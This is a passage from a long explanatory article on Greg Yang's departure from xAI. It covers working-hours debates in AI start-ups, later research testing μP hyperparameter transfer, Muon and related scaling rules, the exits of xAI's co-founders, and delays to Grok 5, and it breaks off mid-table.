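Stronger claims followed in February, after Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba had also left. BestHub's *xAI Turmoil*, a republished summary of an article by a machine learning publication, described Yang and Wu as "pivotal to Grok's mathematical and architectural advances" and said that Ba had contributed expertise in deep learning theory. It warned that losing all three could erode xAI's technical advantage over OpenAI and Google. It attributed its explanations for the departures to unnamed "analysts" and quoted nobody who had worked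 on Grok about what any of the three did there.

The credits look confused. BestHub assigned deep learning theory, which Yang is known for, to Ba, whose best-known work is a training procedure. The word "mathematical" also has two meanings here. BestHub credited Wu with a key part in Grok 3's mathematical reasoning, meaning the model's ability to solve mathematical problems. Yang's published work uses mathematics to understand and train neural networks, which does not by itself make a model better at solving such problems. Tensor Programs and μP both help a company try a new architecture, but neither shows that Yang designed Grok.

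BestHub may still have been right that xAI was weaker without him, since losing a founder who had invented one of its methods could hardly have helped the company. But the article's only evidence about Grok was the reputations of the people who had left. Fortune wrote that month that the loss of half the founding team could complicate Musk's plans to take SpaceX public. That concern is easier to support, because investors can reasonably worry about so many departures without knowing what each founder did.

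### The argument about working hours

Yang's remark about pushing himself hard added to an existing argument about long hours at AI start-ups. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, had already collected examples. An engineer at xAI had described the team as "grinding in the office day and night". Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, had posted photographs of his staff at work around midnight. Another company, Lovable, had promised "Long hours, high pace" in its job descriptions and told candidates that artificial general intelligence was approaching.

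These examples come mostly from companies that were advertising their intensity, so they are better evidence of the image start-ups wanted than of the hours people in the industry typically worked. A 2026 Bloomberg segment, available on Dailymotion, suggested a newer reason for the long days. AI agents can write software around the clock, and the people who direct them find it hard to switch off their laptops while investors press them to beat the competition.

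BestHub drew Yang into this argument by changing what he had said. It reported that he had attributed his illness to "long-term high-intensity work" and extreme pressure at xAI, and it used his case to illustrate how Musk's work culture had strained the staff's health. It left out his belief that he had caught the infection long before. Critics of long hours can fairly cite his experience, but in his original account Yang criticized neither Musk nor the company, and he hoped to work even harder once he was well.

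After two more departures in July 2026, the press treated his case as part of a pattern. Fidji Simo stepped down as OpenAI's chief executive for AGI deployment. AFP's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026) reported that she had been on medical leave since April after a severe flare-up of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition that can cause palpitations, dizziness and fainting. Later that month Lilian Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded with OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Weng did not name a diagnosis, but said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life.

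The Next Web compared all three, though they had given different accounts of their illnesses. Simo had had POTS since 2019, six years before she joined OpenAI, so the job cannot have caused the condition, though it may have contributed to the flare-up. Yang said that hard work had revealed an existing infection. Only Weng blamed her work directly, writing that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her beyond what her health could sustain. She had felt guilty about trying to rest while her colleagues hurried to release Inkling, their first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Three prominent cases cannot show how common such problems are in the industry, and nobody compared the three with executives elsewhere who work similar hours.

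The day after Weng stepped down, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The Next Web doubted that the job would be calmer, since recursive self-improvement is among the most contested problems in the field. But Weng had said she wanted more "predictable" and "scoped" work, and a defined research role at a large company could well be easier on her than helping to run a start-up. Her return to work does not show that she exaggerated her illness.

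Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) used Weng's departure to make nearly the opposite complaint, that AI founders give up too soon. It noted that she had left about a year after her company raised \$2 billion, and that earlier founders had a reputation for enduring far more before abandoning their employees and investors. Axios had already suggested in October 2025 that investors should demand stricter terms to keep founders from leaving. Such terms may be sensible for founders whom a rival can lure away with a better offer, but they don't help when a founder is too sick to run a company.

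Supporters of the pace usually defend it as a choice. Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, told the staff of a company it had acquired that many of its people "literally live where we work", and said it understood this was "not for everyone". An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticized the "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours). According to the article, founders think that the chance for employees to earn "generational wealth" outweighs the human cost, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can work elsewhere.

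This argument is fair when people know what they are risking, but it is weaker if Yang's account of his illness is right, because he could not have weighed the danger of exposing an infection he did not know he had. Many employees also have less freedom than a co-founder to reduce their hours and stay on as an adviser.

The other common defence is competition. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article about the health of people in the AI industry, said that trillions of dollars were at stake and that companies generally believed they could lose their advantage if they slowed down at all. This explains why no company wants to slow down first, but it doesn't show that a 72-hour week produces better models than a shorter one. AEI argued that it might produce worse ones, and wrote that China, where the 996 schedule originated, had banned it partly because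 overwork was hurting innovation.

IT之家 and The Next Web observed that the people stepping away were usually a level below the chief executive. IT之家 gave one exception, Tom Siebel, who founded the software company C3.ai and stepped down as its chief executive in 2025 because an autoimmune disease had damaged his sight. He took the job back in May 2026, telling CNBC that the company's results had been unacceptable.

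## 2024 to 2026: the theory in other researchers' hands

By the time Yang stepped down, other researchers had been able to test μP without him for almost four years. They mostly agree that it lets a developer use a learning rate tuned on a narrow model to train a wide one, but they disagree about why, and some of them get equally good results from a simpler rule.

### Where transfer held and where it broke

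*Tensor Programs V* had shown that settings from a small model could produce a strong model with 6.7 billion parameters, but not that those settings were the best ones for the large model. Lingle, an independent researcher, checked this in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) by training the larger models at several learning rates too. Lingle used 24-layer transformers with widths of 128, 512 and 2,048, and trained each width at five learning rates, each four times the one before. The widest model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 33 billion tokens of web text.

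In the basic setup, the best learning rate for the narrowest model was also the best for the two wider models. It stayed the best when Lingle changed the learning rate schedule, made the batches four times larger or smaller, used newer nonlinearities, or let attention heads share their keys and values. Transfer failed when the normalization layers had trainable multipliers (gains) or when the models used the common form of weight decay. It also failed with the usual attention scaling and with the Lion optimizer, but these two failures went away when Lingle averaged three runs (and, for attention, used 32-bit numbers), so noise probably caused them.

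With the standard parametrization and one learning rate for all layers, the best rate fell by a factor of four each time the width quadrupled. Using the narrowest model's best rate on the widest model would have given a loss of 7.25 instead of 2.74.

Lingle's largest test covered models from 2 million to 10 billion parameters. The same learning rate worked best at all four sizes, though at 10 billion parameters a rate four times higher was only 0.002 worse. When Lingle tried rates a factor of two apart, the best one drifted slightly with width. Tuning a small model therefore gives a good learning rate for a model thousands of times larger, but perhaps not the exact best one. This is stronger evidence for transfer than the GPT-3 experiment, which never varied the large model's settings.

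Blake and colleagues found the same weakness in models built like Meta's Llama and made two changes that correspond to the failures Lingle had found. They removed the trainable gains, which Lingle had found did not improve the largest models, and switched to "independent" weight decay, whose strength does not depend on the learning rate. Transfer then worked about as well as in Yang's original experiments.

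Their own method, u-μP, also lets most of the large matrix multiplications use 8-bit numbers, whereas the μP model in the GPT-3 experiment had needed 32-bit numbers to train at all. u-μP starts all weights at a typical size of 1 and moves the scaling into fixed multipliers, so the numbers inside the network start near the middle of the range that a computer can represent. For a hidden layer of width $n$, the multiplier is $1/\sqrt n$ and the Adam learning rate also falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so a step has the same effect as under μP's $1/n$ rule.

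Tuning also takes fewer runs. A weight's initial size and learning rate are hard to tune separately because the effect of each step depends on its size relative to the weight. Earlier μP projects therefore tried a hundred or more random combinations. Blake and colleagues fixed the initial size at 1 and got close to the best loss by tuning only the learning rate.

### Standard networks with better learning rates

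The most serious challenge to μP as a practical method came from Everett, Xiao and colleagues at Google DeepMind. For *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), they trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using four parametrizations and three optimizers. They found that settings transferred under every parametrization, including the standard one, as long as each kind of layer had its own learning rate. Their best combination for Adam beat μP. It used the standard parametrization, with a constant learning rate for the embeddings and a rate falling as $1/n$ for everything else.

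This is less damaging to Yang's theory than it sounds, because those are μP's learning rates. The table shows how each setting changes when a network becomes 16 times as wide, with all multipliers absorbed into the weights so that the rules are comparable.

| Rule | Embedding learning rate | Hidden and output learning rates | Initial output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one rate for all layers | ÷16 | ÷16 | ÷4 |
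| Everett and colleagues' best rule | unchanged | ÷16 | ÷4 |
| μP | unchanged | ÷16 | ÷16 |

The DeepMind result shows that developers can leave the output initialization unchanged, which makes the method simpler to use. It also contradicts Yang's claim that only μP transfers settings.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached the same rule by comparing μP with a standard network whose single learning rate already falls as $1/n$. They identified four differences between the two, which are the embedding learning rate, the output initialization, the learning rate for normalization layers, and the scaling of attention scores. They then trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations. Almost all of μP's advantage came from the embedding rate. Raising it in the standard network removed the training instabilities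 and made the settings transfer about as well as under μP, and lowering it in μP brought the instabilities back.

*Tensor Programs V* had warned that embeddings learn too slowly when a single learning rate is kept low enough for the hidden layers, so this finding supports part of the original argument. Developers can also use it to decide which part of μP to get right first. But the finding doesn't test the $1/n$ rule for hidden weights, since both networks followed that rule.

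Kosson, Welborn and colleagues questioned that rule in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025). The rule assumes that each training update lines up with the layer's inputs much better than the random initial weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. The researchers, at Amazon and the Swiss university EPFL, measured the alignment in Llama-style models and found that the advantage disappeared soon after training began. One reason is that an update averaged over a very large batch lines up less well with each example in it. Yang, Simon and Bernstein had tested large batches only in small networks.

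Kosson and colleagues argue that the learning rate transfers because of weight decay. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Updates make the weights grow and decay shrinks them. Once the two balance, each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.

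If a network becomes 16 times as wide, μP divides the learning rate $\eta$ of its hidden layers by 16. If the weight decay $\lambda$ stays the same, the fraction by which each step changes the weights falls to a quarter of its value in the narrow network. With independent weight decay, the developer in effect multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, so $\eta\lambda$ doesn't change. At first, each step still changes the wide network's weights by a quarter as large a fraction, but later the two networks change at the same relative rate. The lower learning rate therefore mainly makes the start of training gentler, which developers normally do with a warmup that raises the learning rate gradually. Kosson and colleagues were able to get most of μP's benefit from a longer warmup instead.

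This weakens the theory more than the recipe. A developer who divides the hidden learning rate by 16 and multiplies the decay by 16 gets good transfer whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters when the batch size, the optimizer or another part of the setup changes, because a developer who trusts the original derivation may then work out the wrong rule.

### Fitting a curve instead

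The main alternative is to train many models of different sizes, find the best learning rate for each and extend the trend. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published formulas, derived this way, for the best learning rate and batch size for a given computing budget. Later researchers' formulas based the learning rate on both model size and the amount of data, according to the survey in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026).

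There is a good case for fitting. It needs no assumption about alignment or infinite width, and the developer measures the actual architecture on the actual data. Commercial models grow in width, depth and training data together, and fitting can account for all of these changes, whereas μP covers only width. A company that already trains dozens of small models to predict a large one's performance can collect much of the necessary data from those runs.

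Fitting one curve for a global learning rate can fail when extrapolated to larger models. Everett and colleagues point out that if two layers need different scaling, the mismatch can remain invisible until the model passes some size. The fitted curve cannot reveal this, which is dangerous when a company can afford to train the model only once. The method also requires a search at every size, while μP in principle requires one search at one size.

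Kalra and Barkeshli noticed that the two methods are harder to distinguish than people assume. If the best rate on a fitted curve is $0.3/n$, a developer can define the setting as 0.3 and say that it transfers perfectly. They proposed judging a scheme by how well a simple curve predicts the loss, how harmful a wrong prediction becomes as models grow, and how good the largest models are. μP did well by these measures, and errors in the learning rate mattered less as networks widened. Weight decay made the curves more predictable, but it also made errors more harmful when the training data grew with the model.

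The opposing sides have borrowed from each other. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* uses curve fitting, but argues that developers should transfer an "effective" learning rate that combines the nominal rate with weight decay, much as Kosson and colleagues' analysis suggests. Yang himself had recommended measuring the trend when his theory did not determine how to scale a transformer's depth.

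### Proving that the best rate converges

Yang and his colleagues had a plausible argument and many experiments suggesting that the best learning rate converges under μP as networks get wider, but for several years nobody proved it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof, for networks without nonlinearities trained by plain gradient descent. Soufiane Hayou, now at Johns Hopkins University, had worked with Yang on the paper about depth.

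The idea is easiest to see after one training step on one example, with input $x$ and correct answer $y$. The network has $L$ trainable hidden matrices, and its output after the step is a polynomial in the learning rate:

$$f^{(1)}(x)=f^{(0)}(x)+\phi_1\eta+\phi_2\eta^2+\dots+\phi_L\eta^L.$$

Under μP the starting output $f^{(0)}(x)$ goes to zero as the network widens, because the initial output weights are so small. Hayou showed that $\phi_2$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, $\phi_3$ as $1/n$, and so on. Only the first coefficient survives, and it approaches $L\,y\,K$, where $K$ is the average squared entry of the input. The output is therefore close to $\eta L y K$, which equals the correct answer when

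$$\eta=\frac{1}{LK}.$$

With four trainable matrices and input entries of size 1, the best learning rate approaches 0.25 as the width $n$ grows. At finite width it typically differs from 0.25 by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the difference at width 4,096 is about a quarter of the difference at width 256. In the standard parametrization, the best rate goes to zero as the width grows.

Hayou extended the proof to any fixed number of steps and supported it with experiments on networks with nonlinearities and other optimizers. The theorem covers a much simpler setting than a transformer trained with Adam. It also leaves open whether the best learning rate converges quickly enough to be useful.

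*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* reduces that question to a comparison of two exponents. Suppose the loss of a well-tuned network of width $n$ approaches its infinite-width value as $n^{-\alpha}$, and the best setting approaches its own limit as $n^{-\beta}$. Near the best setting the loss curve is shaped like a bowl, so the penalty for a small error in the setting is proportional to its square, or $n^{-2\beta}$. Tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly if $\beta>\alpha/2$. If both exponents are 1/2, making the small model 16 times as wide cuts the gap in loss to a quarter but cuts the penalty for copying its settings to a sixteenth. If $\beta$ is only 1/4, the penalty also falls to a quarter, and transfer has no such advantage.

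μP does not guarantee the favourable case. In one of the paper's examples, the best learning rate for a two-layer μP network trained on an artificial problem shifted abruptly at width 8,192. A learning rate tuned on a narrower version would have been a poor choice for the wider network.

Real language models seem to avoid this because of what they learn. The researchers split the fall in loss during training between a few dominant directions of weight change and all the others. In Llama-style transformers, the dominant directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The extra improvement in wider models came mainly from the remaining directions, which had more to do with hard examples. A narrow model can be used to find the right learning rate for a wide one because both learn the easy material in much the same way. This is still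 a conjecture, but it explains what *Tensor Programs V* had only described by analogy.

### Depth, batch size and training length

Yang's theory lacked a dependable depth rule for transformers. Under his preferred rule, which multiplies each block's output by $1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ blocks, the two layers of weights inside a block stop interacting as the network gets deeper. *Don’t be lazy*, by researchers at Cerebras and several universities, uses $1/L$ instead and calls the result CompleteP. In a network with 64 blocks, each block's output is then multiplied by 1/64, but the weight changes no longer have to shrink with depth. The term that combines the changes in both layers contributes about 1/64 per block. Together, the blocks contribute about 1, regardless of the network's depth.

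Yang had rejected this choice because it makes neighbouring layers too similar, but it worked best in the Cerebras experiments. The best learning rate and initialization scale stayed the same from 2 layers to 128, whereas under $1/\sqrt L$ they changed with depth. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less computation than μP to reach the same loss in models of the most efficient shape, and 34.4 percent less in models with 179 layers. Developers often choose a width about 100 times the number of layers, but with CompleteP, narrower, deeper models with a ratio of about 10 were nearly as efficient.

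Yang's argument for diversity may still have some merit. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) that settings transferred across depth under both rules, and that $1/\sqrt L$ gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They could not reproduce the failure of $1/\sqrt L$ that the Cerebras group had reported. The $1/L$ rule has the better record, but nobody has established whether $1/\sqrt L$ fails.

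The Apple group also added rules for data. If the batch becomes four times as large, the learning rate and weight decay should both double. If the model trains on four times as many tokens with the same batch size, both should halve. These rules let the group tune each kind of component separately on a model with 50 million parameters, then copy the tuned values to a training run with roughly 600 times as much computation. The large model trained 1.32 times as fast as one with a single set of tuned values for all components, a gain well beyond what the original μTransfer offered.

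Other architectures may need different scaling rules. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) studied nGPT, a transformer that repeatedly rescales its weights and activations to a fixed length. Its settings already accounted for model size, but its best learning rate still changed with width and training length. Shigida and colleagues measured the alignment and found it only partial, so they reduced the hidden learning rate as $n^{-3/4}$. Making the network 16 times as wide therefore divides the rate by 8, where μP would divide it by 16. For longer training they used a cube root, so eight times the data halves the learning rate, whereas the Apple rule would divide it by about 2.8. These rules, which combine theory with measurement, transferred settings across width, depth and training length.

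Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, put the full Tensor Programs framework to a new use: turning a trained small model into the starting point for a larger one. To double a network's width, they replace each hidden unit with two copies and halve the weights that lead from each copy to the next layer. The wider network then computes exactly the same function as the small one. With suitable learning rates, it would continue to do so throughout training, making the extra width pointless, so they add a little random noise to let the copies learn different things. Too much noise would destroy what the small model has learned, and the researchers used a modified Tensor Program to work out how the noise should scale with width. They also extended Microsoft's free μP software to support the method. The group included Hayou, who had worked with Yang, but did this work without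 Yang himself.

### Muon

μP meets the spectral condition that Yang published with James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein by choosing the right learning rate for each layer. An optimizer could instead give every update the right spectral norm directly. Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced as an optimizer for hidden layers, does almost exactly that. Bernstein is one of its authors.

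Muon keeps a running sum $M$ of recent gradients for each weight matrix, as older methods do, and then changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\mathrm{polar}(M).$$

The polar operation keeps the directions in which $M$ acts but sets all its stretching factors to 1. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, an article on computing this quickly, describes Muon as steepest descent under the spectral norm. Every update has spectral norm $\eta$ at any width, as the condition requires for a square hidden matrix. Jordan and colleagues accordingly tell users they shouldn't need to retune the learning rate for a larger model. Non-square matrices need an extra factor.

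The condition also limits the weights themselves. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that adding weight decay to Muon implicitly keeps the weights' spectral norm bounded. *Modular Manifolds*, from the start-up Thinking Machines, goes further and proposes a version of Muon that forces all the stretching factors of a weight matrix to stay equal.

In practice, hyperparameters transfer less perfectly than this suggests. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that μP's scaling helped Muon and two related optimizers, but that their best learning rates could still drift at realistic widths until the researchers explicitly controlled the spectral norm. With good scaling, all three trained Llama-style models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Zhao's *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) argues that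 researchers still know too little about how to guarantee the spectral conditions throughout training. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* also found that Muon spreads its progress over many more directions than Adam does, so the explanation for why a narrow model's settings suit a wide one may not apply to Muon.

It is fair to call Muon related to Yang's theory, but Yang did not invent it. In *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, Chickering (2025) says only that it is "arguable" that the spectral viewpoint helped lead to Muon.

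### Who uses it

In 2024 Lingle wrote that μP was not yet widely adopted and suggested that its complicated theory might be a reason. A year later Kosson and colleagues called it a "cornerstone" of efficient training at scale. They and Lingle list the following models, most of them from developers who described their methods in their own papers:

| Developer or model | Year | Method |
|---|---|---|
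| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | μP for models up to 2.7 billion parameters, but not for the largest, with 13 billion |
| BTLM-3B-8K (Cerebras) | 2023 | μP |
| LLM360 | 2023 | A variant of μP |
| MiniCPM | 2024 | A variant of μP |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2024 | Fitted formulas for learning rate and batch size |
| Falcon | 2025 | A variant of μP |
| Cohere | 2025 | A variant of μP |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | MetaP, an internal method that Meta has not fully described |

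Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, uses Muon for large training runs, according to Jordan and colleagues. The public evidence that OpenAI used μP for GPT-4 is indirect, and Chickering could cite only rumours that several leading laboratories use it at much larger scales. The list is therefore biased toward companies that publish their methods. It still shows that developers with no connection to Yang could use μP, and DeepSeek's models show that a company could also do well without it.

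By 2026 some researchers were using μP routinely. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it only to avoid retuning at every width. Its researchers tuned the learning rate at width 128 and found it nearly optimal up to width 1,024, with a loss at most 0.8 percent worse than the best. Some of their models were mixtures of experts, like Grok-1, and for these they treated the experts and the router as hidden weights. Their models were tiny compared with Grok, but they published a way to apply μP to a mixture of experts, which xAI had to work out for itself in 2023.

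### What the formulas leave out

A table of scaling rules and a software package are enough for an ordinary transformer. Experience still seems to matter when the architecture is new or the training run goes wrong, because the rules and software don't cover those cases.

Even specialists make mistakes with the rules. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a tiny constant, $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero. In a wide network the gradients can become so small that $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible, and the updates then shrink. Everett and colleagues considered this serious enough to propose a version of Adam without the constant. The CompleteP researchers had a rule for scaling $\varepsilon$ but got it wrong for the embeddings, and their released code didn't follow the rule they had recommended. The Apple group discovered the error because it made a coordinate check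 fail, and the CompleteP researchers then corrected their paper and code.

The coordinate check can miss a training problem because it measures only the size of each layer's outputs. Chickering describes a layer whose weights barely change, or do not change at all, but whose outputs still change by a normal amount because its initial weights pass on what earlier layers have learned. The plot then looks right even though part of the network is hardly training. The remedy is simple, which is to measure the spectral norm of the weight changes directly.

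A convenient variant of Muon rescales each update so that its entries are as large as AdamW's, but the learning rate then no longer transfers across widths by itself. The entries of a Muon update for an $n \times n$ matrix are normally about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 1/16 at width 256 and 1/64 at width 4,096. Holding them at a fixed size instead makes the update's spectral norm four times as large at width 4,096 as at width 256. *Remark #1* (2026), a blog post about this variant, calls the point fairly common knowledge but says that "a surprising number of people make this mistake".

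New architectures provide the best evidence about adapting the theory. Many language models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. In 2026, years after this design became common, Chickering and colleagues published what they believe are the first μP rules derived for it. They had to modify the spectral norm because the sharing creates repetition in the weight matrix. But Lingle had found in 2024 that learning rates transferred well with the most extreme form of sharing and no special rule, so developers can sometimes get good results without a derivation.

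Other derivations have come faster. Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, worked out the rules for a design that replaces ordinary attention with a running memory, so that processing long texts takes less computation. Under their rules, learning rates transferred across widths with two optimizers, which they did not do under the standard parametrization. By October 2026, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) had covered models that combine attention with another kind of memory, the state-space model.

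Chickering argues that such work no longer requires Tensor Programs or random matrix theory. In his experience a few rules of thumb are enough, such as treating the weights and their updates as random matrices, even though they are not, and checking that every matrix satisfies the spectral condition. If so, a good engineer who knows some mathematics could do it. But Chickering had derived, implemented and debugged these rules himself, and he may underestimate how much that helped.

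Evidence about diagnosing failed runs is much scarcer, because companies rarely publish their failures. The clearest cases are still in *Tensor Programs V*, where Yang and his colleagues reproduced a large model's instability in a small one and found the cause. Anyone can copy that procedure, but recognizing which of a hundred measurements points to the fault is harder to learn from a paper. None of the published tests compares how quickly people with different amounts of experience identify it.

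## February to December 2026: xAI's staff and its Grok models

Yang was the fourth of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave xAI, and the other seven followed within ten weeks. SpaceX bought the company during that time, and Musk began rebuilding it. By early December, xAI had still not released Grok 5, the large model Musk had promised for early 2026. It released smaller models instead, and in August one of them scored almost as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

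### How the founding team left

Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, covered the exits for Fortune as they happened. The last two names come from The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) adds details about two of the others. A dash means these reports gave no reason.

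| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Oversaw infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher, formerly at Google | February 2025 | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started an investment firm |
| Greg Yang | Deep learning theory | 20 January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | – |
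| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Wanted to reconsider his direction; reported tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard, an AI agent project | Between 11 February and 16 March 2026 | – |
| Guodong Zhang | Led Imagine, the image and video team | Around the second week of March 2026 | – |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | Around the second week of March 2026 | – |
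| Manuel Kroiss | Led pretraining | March 2026 | – |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 | – |

Nolan dates Wu's departure to Monday 9 February and The Next Web to the 10th, probably because he posted on Monday evening in the United States, when it was already Tuesday in Europe. Pohlen's departure date is less clear. Nolan did not count him among the departures on 11 February, but he had gone by 16 March, only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. xAI reportedly paused the project. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported two departures in the week before 16 March. These must have been Zhang and Dai, because only Kroiss and Nordeen then remained. They left while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing xAI.

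Yang's reason for leaving is unusually clear compared with those of the other founders, most of whom said little publicly about why they left. Wu thanked Musk and recalled "all those battles we have fought together". Ba wrote that he wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" and would remain a friend of the team. He also predicted that self-improving AI systems would probably be running within a year. The Next Web wrote that Ba had reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands for better models.

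Yang's field was among the areas most affected by the departures from xAI. Babuschkin, the other co-founder who had worked on *Tensor Programs V*, had left before him. Ba, who left three weeks after Yang, had co-invented Adam, the training procedure to which that paper's most useful rules apply. Wu had been responsible for xAI's foundation models as well as for reasoning, according to The Decoder. Kroiss, who left later, had run the team that would have set the learning rates.

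xAI could still use Adam after its inventor left, and μP after Yang left, but it lost their judgment about when a method will fail. A company can usually get by if one such person leaves and the others stay, but by the end of March xAI no longer had any of them as full-time staff. Kroiss's departure probably affected the daily work of pretraining more than Yang's did.

### A new owner and a rebuilt company

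SpaceX bought xAI in a share exchange on 2 February, two weeks after Yang's announcement. The deal valued xAI at \$250 billion and SpaceX at \$1 trillion. Musk said its purpose was to put data centers in orbit, where he expected computing to be cheapest. Nolan mentioned skeptics who thought the deal was simply a way for SpaceX to help xAI find the enormous sums it needed for chips and electricity.

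In mid-March Musk wrote on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", and compared this with an earlier period at Tesla. According to The Next Web, he also conceded that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The Next Web took this as support for the founders' decision to leave, but it could equally be a criticism of them, since they had built what Musk now wanted to replace. In February he had told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones.

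Musk needed replacements quickly. xAI hired two employees of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, and Musk reviewed rejected job applications again, apologizing to the "many talented people" xAI had turned down. In April, Michael Nicolls, an executive from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, became xAI's president.

xAI also lost many employees who weren't founders. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the SpaceX purchase. Some chose to leave, and the company fired or laid off others. Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them. The figure comes from several people with knowledge of the moves, and it is hard to say what share of the Grok team had left without knowing the team's size. But losing 50 specialists would be serious for almost any AI laboratory.

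Several founders have since started companies. Babuschkin raised \$1.1 billion for River AI in August (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Zhang, Dai and Kroiss announced Epochal, which aims to train AI to forecast events, on 24 November, and Zhang has reportedly invested \$100 million of his own money. Its first product lets AI agents browse the web as it stood on a past date, so that they can practise forecasting without seeing what happened next. Epochal ran agents on 347 live questions from prediction markets, then reran the questions inside its archive weeks later, and the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the archive doesn't leak the answers, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate.

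### What became of Grok 5

Early reports about Yang gave a January release date for Grok 5, which was the earliest month in the planned release window. When Musk described the model in detail at an investment conference on 14 November 2025, the plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model was to have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, and to work with text, images, video and sound. Musk put the chance that it would achieve artificial general intelligence at about 10 percent.

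xAI did not release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. On 8 April Musk said that the company's Colossus II data center was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which of them would become Grok 5. That month he also posted that "Grok 5 is AGI", with no technical report to support the claim. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* reports his schedule for smaller models in the meantime. Grok 4.3, with 0.5 trillion parameters, appeared in a test version on 17 April. Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion, was due in early May, and Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, three weeks later.

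Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, about six weeks late. Shortly before that, Musk had promised models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The company fell far short of that pace with its main models. Grok 4.6 in August was developed from 4.5. Grok 4.7 in September had a new base, but several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in testing in early December.

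On 10 November, somebody asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He said no, called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, and thought Grok 5 should surpass it in perhaps two or three months. That would mean a release in January or February 2027, about a year later than originally planned. There is some reason to doubt this estimate too, given how his other dates and forecasts turned out.

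The delay has several plausible explanations. Musk said in December that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting, in C and C++, the software xAI uses to train and run models, with help from people who had worked on Starlink and the Starship rocket. They must have started between about April and June, soon after Musk announced the rebuilding. He had also decided to add 25 years of SpaceX's engineering data to Grok 5's training. Either change could have delayed a very large model. Trouble with its hyperparameters could have too, but 新智元 reports none.

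### The models that did come out

The table lists the main Grok models released between April and December. The last column gives each model's score on an index in which Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, combines nine benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April (test version) | 0.5 trillion | 17th place in May |
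| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 1.5 trillion | 56 |
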